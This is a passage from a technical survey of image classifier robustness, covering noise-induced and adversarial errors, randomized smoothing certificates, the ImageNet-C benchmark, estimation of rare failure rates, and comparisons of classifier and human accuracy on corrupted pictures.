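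Their second argument needs no assumption about the shape of the boundary. It uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which states that among all regions containing a given share of the noisy copies, a half-space (the region on one side of a flat boundary) has the fewest copies within any given distance of it. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the classifier gets a fraction μ of the noisy copies wrong, at least half of the copies are therefore within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, this distance is 0.23. In tests with 1,000 noisy copies per image, five networks were already close to this limit, so they could hardly have been more robust around noisy images without making fewer errors in noise.

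However, the inequality applies to noisy images, which are at a distance of 39 from the original photograph. It does not show how close the nearest error is to the photograph itself. The evidence for that distance is still the empirical match with a flat boundary.

If the two kinds of error have one source, a remedy for one should help with the other. Ford and colleagues found that both remedies they tested on CIFAR-10 did so. Adversarial training raised the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies are misclassified, and training with Gaussian noise moved the nearest errors farther away. Each method helped most with the kind of error it was designed for. But even a network trained with noise at σ = 0.1 misclassified at least one noisy copy in a thousand for about 40% of the test images. If the decision boundary were flat, it would be at most 0.31 away from those images.

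The link does not extend to every corruption. At the strongest setting of a contrast test on CIFAR-10, the ordinary network classified 85.7% of images correctly, compared with 55.3% for the adversarially trained network and 18.0% for one trained with Gaussian noise up to σ = 0.4. Results with fog were similar. Training can therefore lower a network's contrast threshold while raising both its noise threshold and its worst-case distance.

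Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, used an artificial visual task where they knew the true class boundary. Ordinary test errors tended to be near that boundary, on images that people also find hard, while worst-case errors occurred almost everywhere. When Kindermans and Staats allowed only changes that produced other images possible in the task, 90% of the worst-case errors disappeared, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. These results fit Ford and colleagues' argument about errors in noise, but they also suggest that errors on clean images are largely a separate problem.

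### Randomized smoothing turns a failure rate into a guarantee

A low failure rate under random noise does not guarantee that a network resists small worst-case changes. Suppose a network gives a wrong label only inside a tiny ball of inputs right next to the image. Random noise practically never lands in the ball, so the failure rate is close to 0, but an attacker can reach it with a very small change.

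Randomized smoothing gets around this by replacing the classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define a new classifier that returns whichever label the original network gives most often to noisy copies of the image. The tiny ball hardly affects this vote. If the most frequent label has probability p_A and the next most frequent p_B, the vote cannot change within an L2 distance of

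R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

With two classes, or when the tester cautiously sets p_B to 1 − p_A, the radius becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For example, if a network gives the same label to 99% of noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier's prediction stays the same under any perturbation with an L2 norm below 0.58.

The proof looks for the network whose vote is easiest to overturn. Moving the image by some distance s moves all its noisy copies by s too. Among all networks that give label A to a share p_A of the copies around the original, the one that loses the most copies has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Its share falls to

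Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ),

which stays above one half as long as s is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Every other network keeps at least as large a share, so the guarantee holds for any network whatever its boundary looks like.

With μ = 1 − p_A, this is the same expression as r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). It gives the true distance to the decision boundary if the boundary is flat. Otherwise, it gives a safe distance only for the smoothed classifier, and the network itself may fail much closer to the image.

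In practice, p_A cannot be computed exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate a lower limit for it from 100,000 noisy copies. They pick the candidate label beforehand from 100 separate copies, and the procedure abstains unless the limit is above one half. Li and colleagues later used a similar lower limit for blur.

The number of copies caps R. If all 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit for p_A is 0.99993 and R is about 3.8σ. With 10,000 copies, the cap is about 3.2σ. A larger σ raises the cap, but it also hides more of the image, so accuracy drops.

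A noise probe can't supply this guarantee, because it stops when the prediction changes and reports the noise strength at that point. Smoothing requires the failure rate at one fixed strength, measured with new noise on every copy of the image and no stopping rule. It also requires a network that classifies noisy images well, which usually means training it on them.

### Smoothing from 2019 to 2026

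Cohen and colleagues tested a smoothed classifier on 500 ImageNet photographs. For 49% of them, the classifier was correct and provably stayed correct under any change within an L2 distance of 0.5. That distance is enough to change ten pixel values by 40 grey levels each, or 1,000 of them by 4.

The main improvement since then has been to clean up each noisy copy before classifying it. The usual tool is a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, noticed that the cleaned image can differ from the original in ways that confuse the classifier, so they trained the classifier on the most damaging cases. The share of photographs with a correct and guaranteed label rose considerably:

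| L2 distance | Cohen and colleagues | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| 1 | 37% | 64% |
| 2 | 19% | 40% |
| 3 | 12% | 29% |

The newer figures come from only 100 photographs, so each could easily be off by five percentage points. Both columns also use the best σ for each distance, and no single classifier achieves all the figures in its column.

In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) used an off-the-shelf diffusion model and measured certified accuracy at different noise levels. With σ = 0.5, it was 64.4% at a distance of 0.5 and zero at a distance of 2, which is further than 10,000 noisy copies can certify at that σ. Raising σ to 1 gave 47.8% and 24.0% at the same distances. They then let a second smoothed network choose σ for each image, and reached 60.6% and 17.0% with one classifier. This is a better compromise than either fixed value,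 although σ = 0.5 is slightly ahead at every distance they list up to 1.5.

Cohen and colleagues' procedure is also slow. At 110 seconds per photograph, it would need more than 1,500 GPU-hours for the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, according to *RRISE* (2026). Several methods from 2026 use fewer noisy copies or none. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a formula and is nearly ten times as fast as standard smoothing. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) is 9 to 12 times as fast as the diffusion-based methods, which remain more accurate on ImageNet.

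Another approach, used in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), replaces noise with networks whose outputs cannot change faster than the input does. The top class's lead over the next class then gives a distance within which the prediction cannot change. This guarantee has no statistical uncertainty and does not require thousands of passes per image. Earlier networks of this type were small and performed poorly on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues trained versions with one to two billion parameters and improved on the earlier results by up to 8% at a distance of 1.

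All of these guarantees cover only small L2 changes. Halving the contrast of a photograph with a certified distance of 3 could still change the classifier's prediction, because it can easily move the image an L2 distance of 48.

### Noise and stronger attacks on MNIST

The clearest side-by-side figures for probes and strong attacks are from 2018, when Schott and colleagues ran both on six MNIST classifiers. The Madry model in the table is an adversarially trained network that was then the best-known defence. The nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the most similar training image. ABS ("analysis by synthesis"), which Schott and colleagues designed, learns a generator for each of the ten digits and picks the digit whose generator best reproduces the image. Two of the classifiers first round every pixel to black or white.

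| Classifier | Gaussian noise (L2) | All L2 attacks | Salt-and-pepper noise (pixels) | Pointwise Attack (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 5.2 | 1.1 | 44 | 9 |
| Plain network, rounded pixels | 3.4 | 0.9 | 44 | 11 |
| Nearest neighbour | infinite | 1.5 | 161 | 10 |
| Madry model | 5.4 | 1.4 | 13.5 | 4 |
| ABS | 10.9 | 2.3 | 182.5 | 22 |
| ABS, rounded pixels | 5.6 | 1.3 | 158.5 | 36.5 |

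All figures are medians. The infinite one means that Gaussian noise failed to flip the label of at least half of the digits.

The classifiers rank quite differently under noise than under the stronger attacks. Salt-and-pepper noise has to change nearly four times as many pixels to fool the nearest-neighbour classifier as to fool the plain network, but the Pointwise Attack needs almost the same number for both. The two versions of ABS also swap places in the ranking. The Madry model is the weakest of the six by both pixel counts, because its training protected it against small changes to every pixel but not against large changes to a few.

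The infinite figure for nearest neighbour may be partly due to the search stopping at a maximum noise level. If the strongest noise had a standard deviation of 58% of the pixel range, as in Baidu's similar module, clipping would limit its length on a black-and-white digit to about 10.6. The ABS median of 10.9 is close to that limit. The two classifiers might therefore differ less in their tolerance of noise than they appear to, but this depends on how the version of Foolbox that Schott and colleagues used scaled its noise.

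### Why the ratio is about 5 and not 28

For the plain network, the noise threshold is 4.7 times the distance the best attacks found. Under the √d rule, the ratio would be nearer √784, or 28. Schott and colleagues do not discuss this gap, so the explanations here are inferences.

If noise on a black-and-white digit has a length of 5.2 after clipping, its standard deviation before clipping was about 0.26. If the decision boundary were flat and at a distance of 1.1, noise of that strength would change the label in about one draw in 70,000. Even a thousand draws would almost never produce a change, so repeated draws can't account for the whole gap.

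Ford and colleagues tested a plain MNIST network at a single noise strength, σ = 0.3, without searching for the worst draw. It still classified 96.9% of the digits correctly. Schott and colleagues tested a different plain MNIST network with a search that kept the first success among hundreds of draws, and slightly weaker noise changed the prediction for half of the digits. Such a search would produce this kind of gap, so the repeated draws probably explain part of it, though the networks also differ.

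Clipping is another likely cause, because the √d rule assumes noise with no preferred direction, and clipped noise on MNIST clearly has one. Clipping shifts black and white pixels by 0.4σ on average, which is about 0.1 here. Over 784 pixels, this shift has a length of 2.9, and it is nearly the same in every draw. If only a third of it points towards the boundary, it moves the image 1.0 of the 1.1 needed.

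The boundary may also curve towards the image, and the prediction can flip to any of nine wrong labels instead of just one. However, 1.1 is only the smallest distance that any attack found, so the true minimum may be lower and the true ratio higher. Measuring the failure rate at several fixed strengths, with and without clipping, would separate most of these effects.

### Noise as a check on stronger attacks

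An attack that looks for the smallest perturbation should never do worse than random noise. If it does on some image, the attack has failed there, because the noise is a smaller perturbation that also changes the prediction.

DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly steps towards a flat approximation of the decision boundary, needed a median L2 distance of 9.0 to change the Madry model's predictions, while Gaussian noise needed only 5.4. DeepFool's result alone would have made the model look extremely robust, but the Boundary Attack, which does not use gradients, found changes with a median distance of 1.4. DeepFool had worked well on the plain network, with a median of 1.2, so an attack that succeeds on one classifier may fail on another.

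An attack can pass this check and still be weak. A different gradient attack that takes many small steps reached a distance of 4.8 on the Madry model, beating noise but still needing more than three times the distance that the Boundary Attack needed. A result only slightly better than noise should also raise suspicion, because noise normally needs a perturbation several times larger than a good attack does.

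Ford and colleagues also propose testing whether defences improve accuracy in Gaussian noise. They tested several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression, random resizing and reduced colour depth. None improved accuracy. A noise test would have cast doubt on these defences from the start, with much less work than designing a new attack. The test should run on images in memory, because compression can distort the result. One network correctly classified 57% of images with strong noise in memory, but only 10% of the published JPEG versions.

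A defence can also fail this check even though it works, so a failure justifies closer scrutiny but not automatic rejection. The Madry model resists small L∞ changes on MNIST. The best attacks needed a median change of 0.34 to fool it, compared with 0.08 for the plain network. Yet Ford and colleagues found that its accuracy under noise at σ = 0.3 was only 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The model apparently learned to round pixels to black or white internally, which removes any change below the rounding threshold, but strong noise pushes many pixels past that threshold.

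Testing with noise can expose a failed attack or a doubtful defence, but a high noise threshold does not show that a classifier can resist an adversary. On most digits, Gaussian noise did not fool the nearest-neighbour classifier at any strength tested, but an attacker could fool it with a change of length 1.5.

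## Smallest flips compared with fixed severities and failure rates

Many robustness benchmarks corrupt every image at a few preset strengths and report the classifier's accuracy at each one, rather than searching for each image's threshold, the smallest strength that changes the prediction. Thresholds give similar information, because the classifier should still label an image correctly at any strength below that image's threshold.

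### From thresholds to an accuracy curve

Suppose that five images have the thresholds 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and infinity. The median is 0.2. At strength 0.15, two images have flipped and three have not, so accuracy is 60%. Repeating the count at every strength gives a curve that falls in steps:

| Strength ε | Images not yet flipped | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.05 | 5 | 100% |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 4 | 80% |
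| 0.1 to 0.2 | 3 | 60% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 2 | 40% |
| 0.4 and above | 1 | 20% |

The area under the curve is the mean threshold if a failed search counts as the upper limit of the search. With a limit of 1, the mean is (0.05 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 1)/5 = 0.35, and adding up the area under each step of the curve also gives 0.35. A benchmark that averages accuracy over a few evenly spaced strengths therefore roughly estimates the mean threshold.

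The curve equals ordinary accuracy only if no prediction returns to the correct label after a flip and the search doesn't redraw the noise. Otherwise, a linear search makes the curve too low. An image that flips at 0.1 and recovers by 0.15 counts as an error on the curve, but the classifier labels it correctly when tested directly at 0.15. Redrawing the noise has a larger effect. In the flat-boundary model with steps of 0.01r, half of the searches have stopped by a noise level of 0.63r, so the curve is at 50%. In a direct test at that level with one new draw per image, accuracy would be 94%.

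Binary search can make the curve too high. With its threshold of 0.7, the cat picture counts as correct at 0.32, even though the classifier predicts "fox" there. A coarse linear search can cause the same error, but for contrast and blur this happens only between its grid points.

### ImageNet-C and its mean corruption error

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C, the standard benchmark with preset strengths, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 15 corruptions to the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, each at five severity levels, which makes 3.75 million test images:

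- Noise: Gaussian, shot (from the graininess of light itself) and impulse
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- Digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Three of the five probes have a counterpart among the main corruptions in Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark, counting impulse noise, which is a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise. Gaussian blur is one of four extra corruptions that researchers may use while still adjusting a classifier. Uniform noise is not included, and Hendrycks and Dietterich give it as an example of a distortion that researchers may train on.

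Let E(s, c) be the classifier's error rate on corruption c at severity s. The corruption error divides the sum over the five levels by the same sum for AlexNet, an influential network from 2012:

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [E_AlexNet(1, c) + … + E_AlexNet(5, c)].

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

Dividing by AlexNet's error adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others, but it can change a ranking. Suppose that AlexNet's average error is 90% under noise and 50% under brightness changes. Classifier A errs on 45% of images under both, and classifier B errs on 63% under noise and 30% under brightness changes. A has the lower plain average, 45% against 46.5%, but B has the lower mCE, 65% against 70%, because the division gives more weight to errors on a corruption that AlexNet handles well.

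A second score, the relative mCE, first subtracts each network's error on clean images, so it measures only the accuracy lost to corruption. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105%, meaning that it made fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images but lost slightly more accuracy to corruption. Testers who measure thresholds can enter 0 for images the network misclassified before any corruption, which mixes clean errors into the result as mCE does, or leave those images out, which is closer to the relative mCE.

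Published ImageNet-C results are not always comparable. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have used slightly different pipelines for the benchmark, and it reports the plain average error alongside mCE. The images are also stored as JPEGs, and the compression can distort noise results.

### The benchmark still separates current models

*DINOv3* (2025), which presents a large vision network from Meta, compares nine pretrained networks. The researchers kept each network fixed and trained only a linear classifier on top of it, using clean ImageNet photographs. ImageNet-ReaL, in the third column, is the ImageNet validation set relabelled with fewer mistakes.

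| Network | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-ReaL accuracy | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 90.4 | 19.6 |
| PEcore | 89.3 | 90.4 | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 89.9 | 24.1 |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | 88.0 | 90.3 | 27.1 |
| AIMv2 | 87.9 | 89.7 | 29.5 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 90.5 | 30.0 |
| Web-DINO | 85.9 | 88.6 | 31.2 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9 | 89.5 | 33.0 |
| Franca | 84.8 | 89.2 | 40.0 |

The scores on ImageNet-ReaL are within two points of each other, while the ImageNet-C errors range from 19.6 to 40.0. SigLIP 2 is almost level with PEcore on clean photographs but more than seven points worse on corrupted ones. ImageNet-C is therefore far from saturated, and it reveals differences between networks with nearly equal clean accuracy. These figures are not directly comparable with ResNet-50's 76.7%, because the newer networks received larger images, 448 or 512 pixels wide.

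### Equal levels are not equally hard

Someone has to choose which strengths of fog and noise to call severity 3. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) tried to make that choice less arbitrary in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*. They tested classifiers that score an image on a list of nameable concepts and then derive the label from those scores. They used four corruptions from ImageNet-C and six new ones that imitate sensor faults, such as dead pixels and missing lines.

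For the new corruptions, they chose strengths by measuring how similar the corrupted images were to the originals, before testing any classifier. One measure was the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is mean squared distance on a logarithmic scale. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

PSNR = −10 log₁₀(mean squared distance).

A PSNR of 20 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 0.1. The other measure was structural similarity (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and equals 1 for identical images. Level 1 required a PSNR near 25, and level 5 required a PSNR of about 12 to 14 and an SSIM of 0.30 to 0.40. Not every corruption could meet both targets.

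The calibration did not make the levels equally hard across corruption types. At level 5, Gaussian noise had a PSNR of 13.4 and patch masking, which covers up to 30% of the picture with a block, had 11.8, so by that measure masking changes the image more. Yet the three classifiers, which were right on 70–76% of clean ImageNet photographs, were right on 47–54% of the masked ones and only 5–9% of the noisy ones. SSIM, at 0.67 for masking and 0.17 for noise, matched the order of difficulty for these two. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a level is comparable within one type of corruption but not across types.

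The original ImageNet-C levels differ just as much. In the same measurements, the mildest fog had a PSNR of 14.4 and the harshest JPEG compression had a PSNR of 24.7. The root-mean-square change in pixel values is therefore about 0.19 for the mildest fog and only 0.06 for the harshest compression.

A better similarity measure may not exist. Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, needed a severity scale for a training method and tried SSIM and four other measures on 500 image pairs at each strength. Some measures tracked human and classifier accuracy for rotations and shifts, and others did so for colour changes, but none worked for every transformation, and the researchers dropped the approach. Dividing by a reference classifier's errors, as mCE does, removes the need for a similarity measure but makes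 the score depend on that classifier's particular weaknesses. Human accuracy is another possible reference.

### What lies between the levels

Zhang and colleagues' PSNR figures also show how far apart the ImageNet-C levels are. For Gaussian noise, they correspond to these root-mean-square changes after clipping:

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change as a share of the pixel range | 6.0% | 8.5% | 12.0% | 16.2% | 21.4% |

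Each severity level has 32–43% more noise than the one before. If one classifier starts to fail on a photograph at 12.5% noise and another at 16%, both are right at level 3 and wrong at level 4, so the benchmark gives them the same score. The benchmark also has no noise level below 6%, and an unusually fragile classifier might already fail at that level.

A few corruption strengths can be enough for averages over many images. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied the lists of numbers that networks such as OpenAI's CLIP compute to describe an image. They corrupted each image at several strengths and measured the radius of the smallest ball containing all the resulting descriptions. A larger radius means the corruption changes the description more. Under JPEG compression, five evenly spaced strengths gave nearly the final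 value, while it took at least 20 strengths when they were chosen at random.

The likely reason is that evenly spaced strengths include the strongest setting, which usually changes the description most. The strongest of five random settings reaches only 5/6 of the range on average, and the strongest of 20 reaches 20/21. Including the strongest setting helps with measures that depend mostly on the extremes, but not with finding a first flip, which can occur in a narrow stretch anywhere along the path, as it did for the cat picture.

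Liu and colleagues also found that average accuracy on an image's corrupted copies is roughly a linear function of this radius. Measuring the radius requires no labels, so a tester could fit the line on labelled photographs and then estimate the loss of accuracy on new, unlabelled ones. But the estimate is an average over corruption strengths, so it does not give the strength at which an answer changes.

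### When corruption corrects a wrong answer

A threshold search leaves out any image that the classifier gets wrong at the start. A benchmark includes these images at every level, and corruption sometimes corrects them. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* measured how often this happens in 13 models that answer multiple-choice questions about pictures. The researchers applied 19 corruptions at five levels to the pictures for 849 questions. Averaged over everything, the answers fell into four groups:

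| Answer on the clean picture | Still or newly right after corruption | Still or newly wrong after corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 39.9% | 12.0% |
| Wrong | 4.8% | 43.2% |

Accuracy fell from 52.0% to 44.7%. The net loss of 7.2 points combines 12.0 points of new errors with 4.8 points of corrections. An accuracy curve built from linear-search thresholds would leave out the corrections, so it would average at most 39.9% over the same levels.

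As severity rises, more wrong answers become right, but more of the initially right answers also become wrong, and this second effect is larger. Chance probably explains some of the corrections. On a question with four options, a model that drops a wrong answer and picks one of the other three at random will be right a third of the time.

The rates are not typical of everyday pictures, because the researchers kept only questions on which the answers of three small models changed with severity, but they are still useful for comparing models. Qwen2.5-VL had the highest accuracy both before corruption (66.7%) and after it (55.2%), but its accuracy also fell the most. Falcon2-VLM lost only 4 points, from a starting accuracy of 44.1%. Qwen2.5-VL is therefore the better choice for blurred pictures, even though a ranking by lost accuracy would put it last.

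### Estimating a failure rate

Neither a threshold nor a benchmark score shows how often noise makes a classifier fail on a particular image. ImageNet-C contains one noisy copy of each photograph per level, so 99% accuracy at some level could mean that every photograph fails under 1% of noise patterns, or that 1% of the photographs fail under all of them. A search that stops at the first flip shows that some pattern causes an error, but not how common such patterns are.

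The failure rate μ fills both gaps. To estimate it, the tester fixes the strength, draws N noise patterns for one image and counts the k errors. The estimate is p = k/N. Suppose that a classifier mislabels 12 of 10,000 noisy copies, so that p = 0.12%. The Wilson interval, which stays reliable when errors are few, is

[p + z²/2N ± z√(p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N²)] / (1 + z²/N),

where z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. This gives 0.139% ± 0.070%, so the true rate probably lies between 0.07% and 0.21%. If there had been no errors at all, the rate could still be as high as about 3/N, or 0.03%, because a classifier with that rate has a 5% chance of passing 10,000 draws without an error.

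A search that tries up to 1,000 patterns at the same strength has a 70% chance (1 − 0.9988¹⁰⁰⁰) of finding at least one that flips the label. It would usually, and correctly, record a failure at this strength, even though only about one noisy copy in 830 flips the label.

Probabilistic robustness requires the failure rate to be below a chosen tolerance, rather than zero. With a tolerance of 0.1%, the test above is inconclusive because the interval includes rates both above and below 0.1%. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many copies.

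### Errors too rare to sample directly

When errors are very rare, simple counting becomes impractical. To estimate a rate to within about 10%, a tester needs around 100 errors, and at a rate of 3 in 10 million that takes 330 million noisy copies. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted a method called multi-level splitting, which dates from a 1951 paper on particle transmission. It approaches the error in stages:

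1. Draw 10,000 noisy copies. For each, compute the best wrong class's score minus the correct class's score. The difference is negative as long as the label is correct.
2. Set a level that the highest tenth of the copies reach, and discard the rest.
3. Duplicate the survivors until there are 10,000 again. Move each one by many small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level, so that the copies spread out over all the noise patterns that reach it.
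4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with higher levels. When at least a tenth of the copies are misclassified, stop and record that share.

Each completed stage multiplies the estimate by 0.1. If there are six stages and 30% of the copies are wrong at the end, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁶ × 0.3, or 3 in 10 million. With 1,000 steps per copy, this takes about 60 million evaluations of the network. Estimating a rate a million times lower would take about 120 million evaluations, compared with 330 trillion for simple counting.

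Webb and colleagues checked the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that the network could violate 172 of 500 safety properties. Counting errors among 10 billion random inputs missed eight of these. Splitting found a violation for all 172, typically in three seconds instead of three minutes. On image classifiers, its estimates agreed with simple counting wherever errors were common enough to count. Those tests used uniform noise within a fixed range, as the uniform probe does.

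Splitting needs the class scores, so unlike a probe, it cannot test a service that returns only a label. It also needs a stopping point in case no errors exist, so Webb and colleagues treat any failure rate below a preset minimum as zero. Because an attacker could still exploit errors rarer than that, they recommend using the distance to the nearest error instead of the failure rate when there is a capable adversary.

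Even a failure rate needs to be measured at more than one noise strength. Webb and colleagues trained an MNIST network to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel and, at points during training, measured its failure rate under uniform noise. The rate fell as training went on when the noise was up to 0.2, but with noise of up to 0.3 it began to rise after about 20 passes through the training data. A tester who measured only at 0.2 would have concluded that the training was still helping.

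## Comparison with human vision

To judge a classifier by its threshold, a tester needs to know how well people recognise the same kind of picture at the same corruption strength. A label change is a fault if people can still name the object, but not if the picture has become unrecognisable to everyone. Suppose that, at some blur width, half of a classifier's labels have flipped and people still recognise 95% of the pictures. Then, on at least 45% of the pictures, the classifier fails where people succeed.

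### How to measure a human threshold

Searching for the smallest corruption that changes the answer does not work on people, because anyone who has seen the original picture remembers what it shows and can keep naming it under any amount of noise. Researchers therefore show each picture to a person only once, at one corruption strength, and vary the strength across pictures. This gives a curve of accuracy against strength for the whole set, but no threshold for any single picture.

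Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, used a procedure that several later studies adapted:

1. A small square marks the centre of the screen for 300 milliseconds.
2. The corrupted picture appears for 200 milliseconds.
3. A noise pattern replaces it for another 200 milliseconds, which limits how long the brain can go on processing the picture.
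4. The observer has 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair. A missing answer counts as an error.

The human threshold is the corruption strength at which accuracy falls to a chosen level. A level of 50% works for a task with 16 categories, where guessing gives 6.25% accuracy. Guessing between two options already gives 50%, so the researcher has to choose a higher level, such as 75%. Thresholds from tasks with different numbers of options are therefore not interchangeable.

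Geirhos and colleagues gave networks the same test. For each of the 16 categories, they added up the network's probabilities for all the ImageNet classes in it, and took the category with the highest total as the network's answer. Confusing two breeds of dog does not count as an error on this test, so a network usually tolerates more corruption than on a test with 1,000 labels.

### People and networks in 2017 and 2018

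The 2018 study had twelve experiments and 82,880 trials, with three to six observers per experiment. People and the three networks (ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet) did about equally well when only the colours changed. People were slightly better at low contrast and clearly better under uniform noise and blur.

An earlier version of the work, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues' *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), gives exact accuracies for uniform noise with a half-width of 0.1, on pixel values between 0 and 1:

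| | No noise | Half-width 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% |

As noise increased, VGG-16's accuracy went from nine percentage points above human accuracy to 31 points below it. VGG-16 fell to 50% accuracy at a noise half-width below 0.1, while people fell to 50% at a half-width above 0.1.

People scored only 80.5% without noise because the pictures were grey and had 30% of their original contrast. Geirhos and colleagues lowered the contrast so that noise up to a half-width of 0.35 would need no clipping. Lowering the contrast also makes the noise more than three times as strong relative to the picture, so a half-width of 0.1 at 30% contrast is comparable to 0.33 at full contrast. The thresholds from this experiment therefore cannot be compared directly with those from an ordinary noise probe,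 which leaves the contrast unchanged.

The gap between people and networks was much smaller when contrast was reduced. In the 2017 tests, people, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet all scored 91–94% at full contrast. As contrast fell, GoogLeNet and AlexNet declined faster than people, but VGG-16 did not. At 1% contrast, people were guessing, while VGG-16 still got 17.5% right. File compression also affected this experiment. When three observers repeated it with losslessly stored pictures instead of JPEGs, their accuracy rose by 2.7 percentage points.

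As the pictures became harder, the networks also began to choose mostly from a few of the 16 categories, while people spread their answers fairly evenly over all of them. ResNet-152 classified almost every picture with strong noise as a bottle.

### Larger networks caught up on noise and contrast

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, compared 52 models with 90 human observers, tested in 85,120 trials, on 17 sets of altered pictures. The best models had become more accurate than people on 12 of the sets, including uniform noise and low contrast. People were still more accurate on blurred pictures, sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

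The amount of training data mattered most. Standard ImageNet networks learn from about 1.3 million images. A vision transformer trained on 14 million images exceeded average human accuracy, and Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained on 300 million, did so by a wide margin.

Equal accuracy can still hide many faults, because a network and a person may fail on different pictures. To measure this, Geirhos and colleagues showed the same pictures to several people and computed the error consistency,

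κ = (c − e)/(1 − e).

Error consistency is κ = (c − e)/(1 − e), where c is the share of pictures that a person and a network both get right or both get wrong, and e is the share expected by chance. If their accuracies are p and q, then e = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). For example, if each is right on 80% of noisy pictures, e = 0.68. The person is then right and the network wrong on 16% of the pictures if κ = 0, and on 8% if κ = 0.5. More accurate models were also more consistent with human errors on the five image sets where people outperformed models, including blur, but not on the 12 where models outperformed people.

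### Measuring strength by what people can see

These experiments set each corruption's strength in its own units, such as pixels of blur, which are a poor guide to how much of a picture remains visible. Shen, Hu and colleagues tried to fix this in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*. They rescaled strength with Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), an estimate of how much of the original picture's information a viewer can still extract from the corrupted copy.

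VIF splits a picture into details of different sizes and assumes that a corruption weakens each detail, adds noise to it, or both. It also assumes that the eye and brain add some noise of their own. For details of one size in one place,

VIF = log(1 + g²s²/(v + n)) / log(1 + s²/n),

where s² is the variance of the detail in the original, g is the fraction of it that survives, v is the variance of the added noise and n is the variance of the viewer's own noise. For a whole picture, the software adds up the numerators and the denominators separately before dividing.

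For example, take s² = 255 and n = 1. Halving the contrast (g = 0.5, v = 0) gives a VIF of 0.75, while adding noise with the same mean squared distance (g = 1, v = 63.75) gives 0.29. The two changes are equal in L2 distance, but the noise is a much larger degradation as measured by VIF.

Shen and colleagues defined the visual change as Δv = 1 − VIF, or 0 if the corruption makes the picture clearer than the original. It runs from 0 for the original to 1 when no visual information is left. They corrupted pictures at random strengths, sorted the copies into 40 bands of Δv, computed the accuracy in each band and fitted a smooth curve that can't rise. The curve therefore hides cases where the correct label returns at a higher strength. The area under it is the average accuracy over the full range of Δv.

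Two indices compare a network's curve with the human one. Let H and M be the areas under the human and the network curve. Let H⁺ be the area between the curves where people are ahead, and M⁺ the area between them where the network is ahead. Then

- Human-Relative Model Robustness Index (HMRI) = 1 − H⁺/H
- Model Robustness Superiority Index (MRSI) = M⁺/M

An HMRI of 1 means the network does at least as well as people at every level of visual change, and an MRSI above 0 means it does better at some level. Suppose people classify 90% of pictures correctly up to Δv = 0.8 and 40% beyond it, while a network classifies 80% and 50% correctly. Then H = 0.80, M = 0.74, H⁺ = 0.08 and M⁺ = 0.02, so the HMRI is 0.90 and the MRSI is 0.027. The averages H and M alone would show that the network is six points behind people, but not that it does better when Δv is above 0.8.

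### 7,718 people and 21 networks

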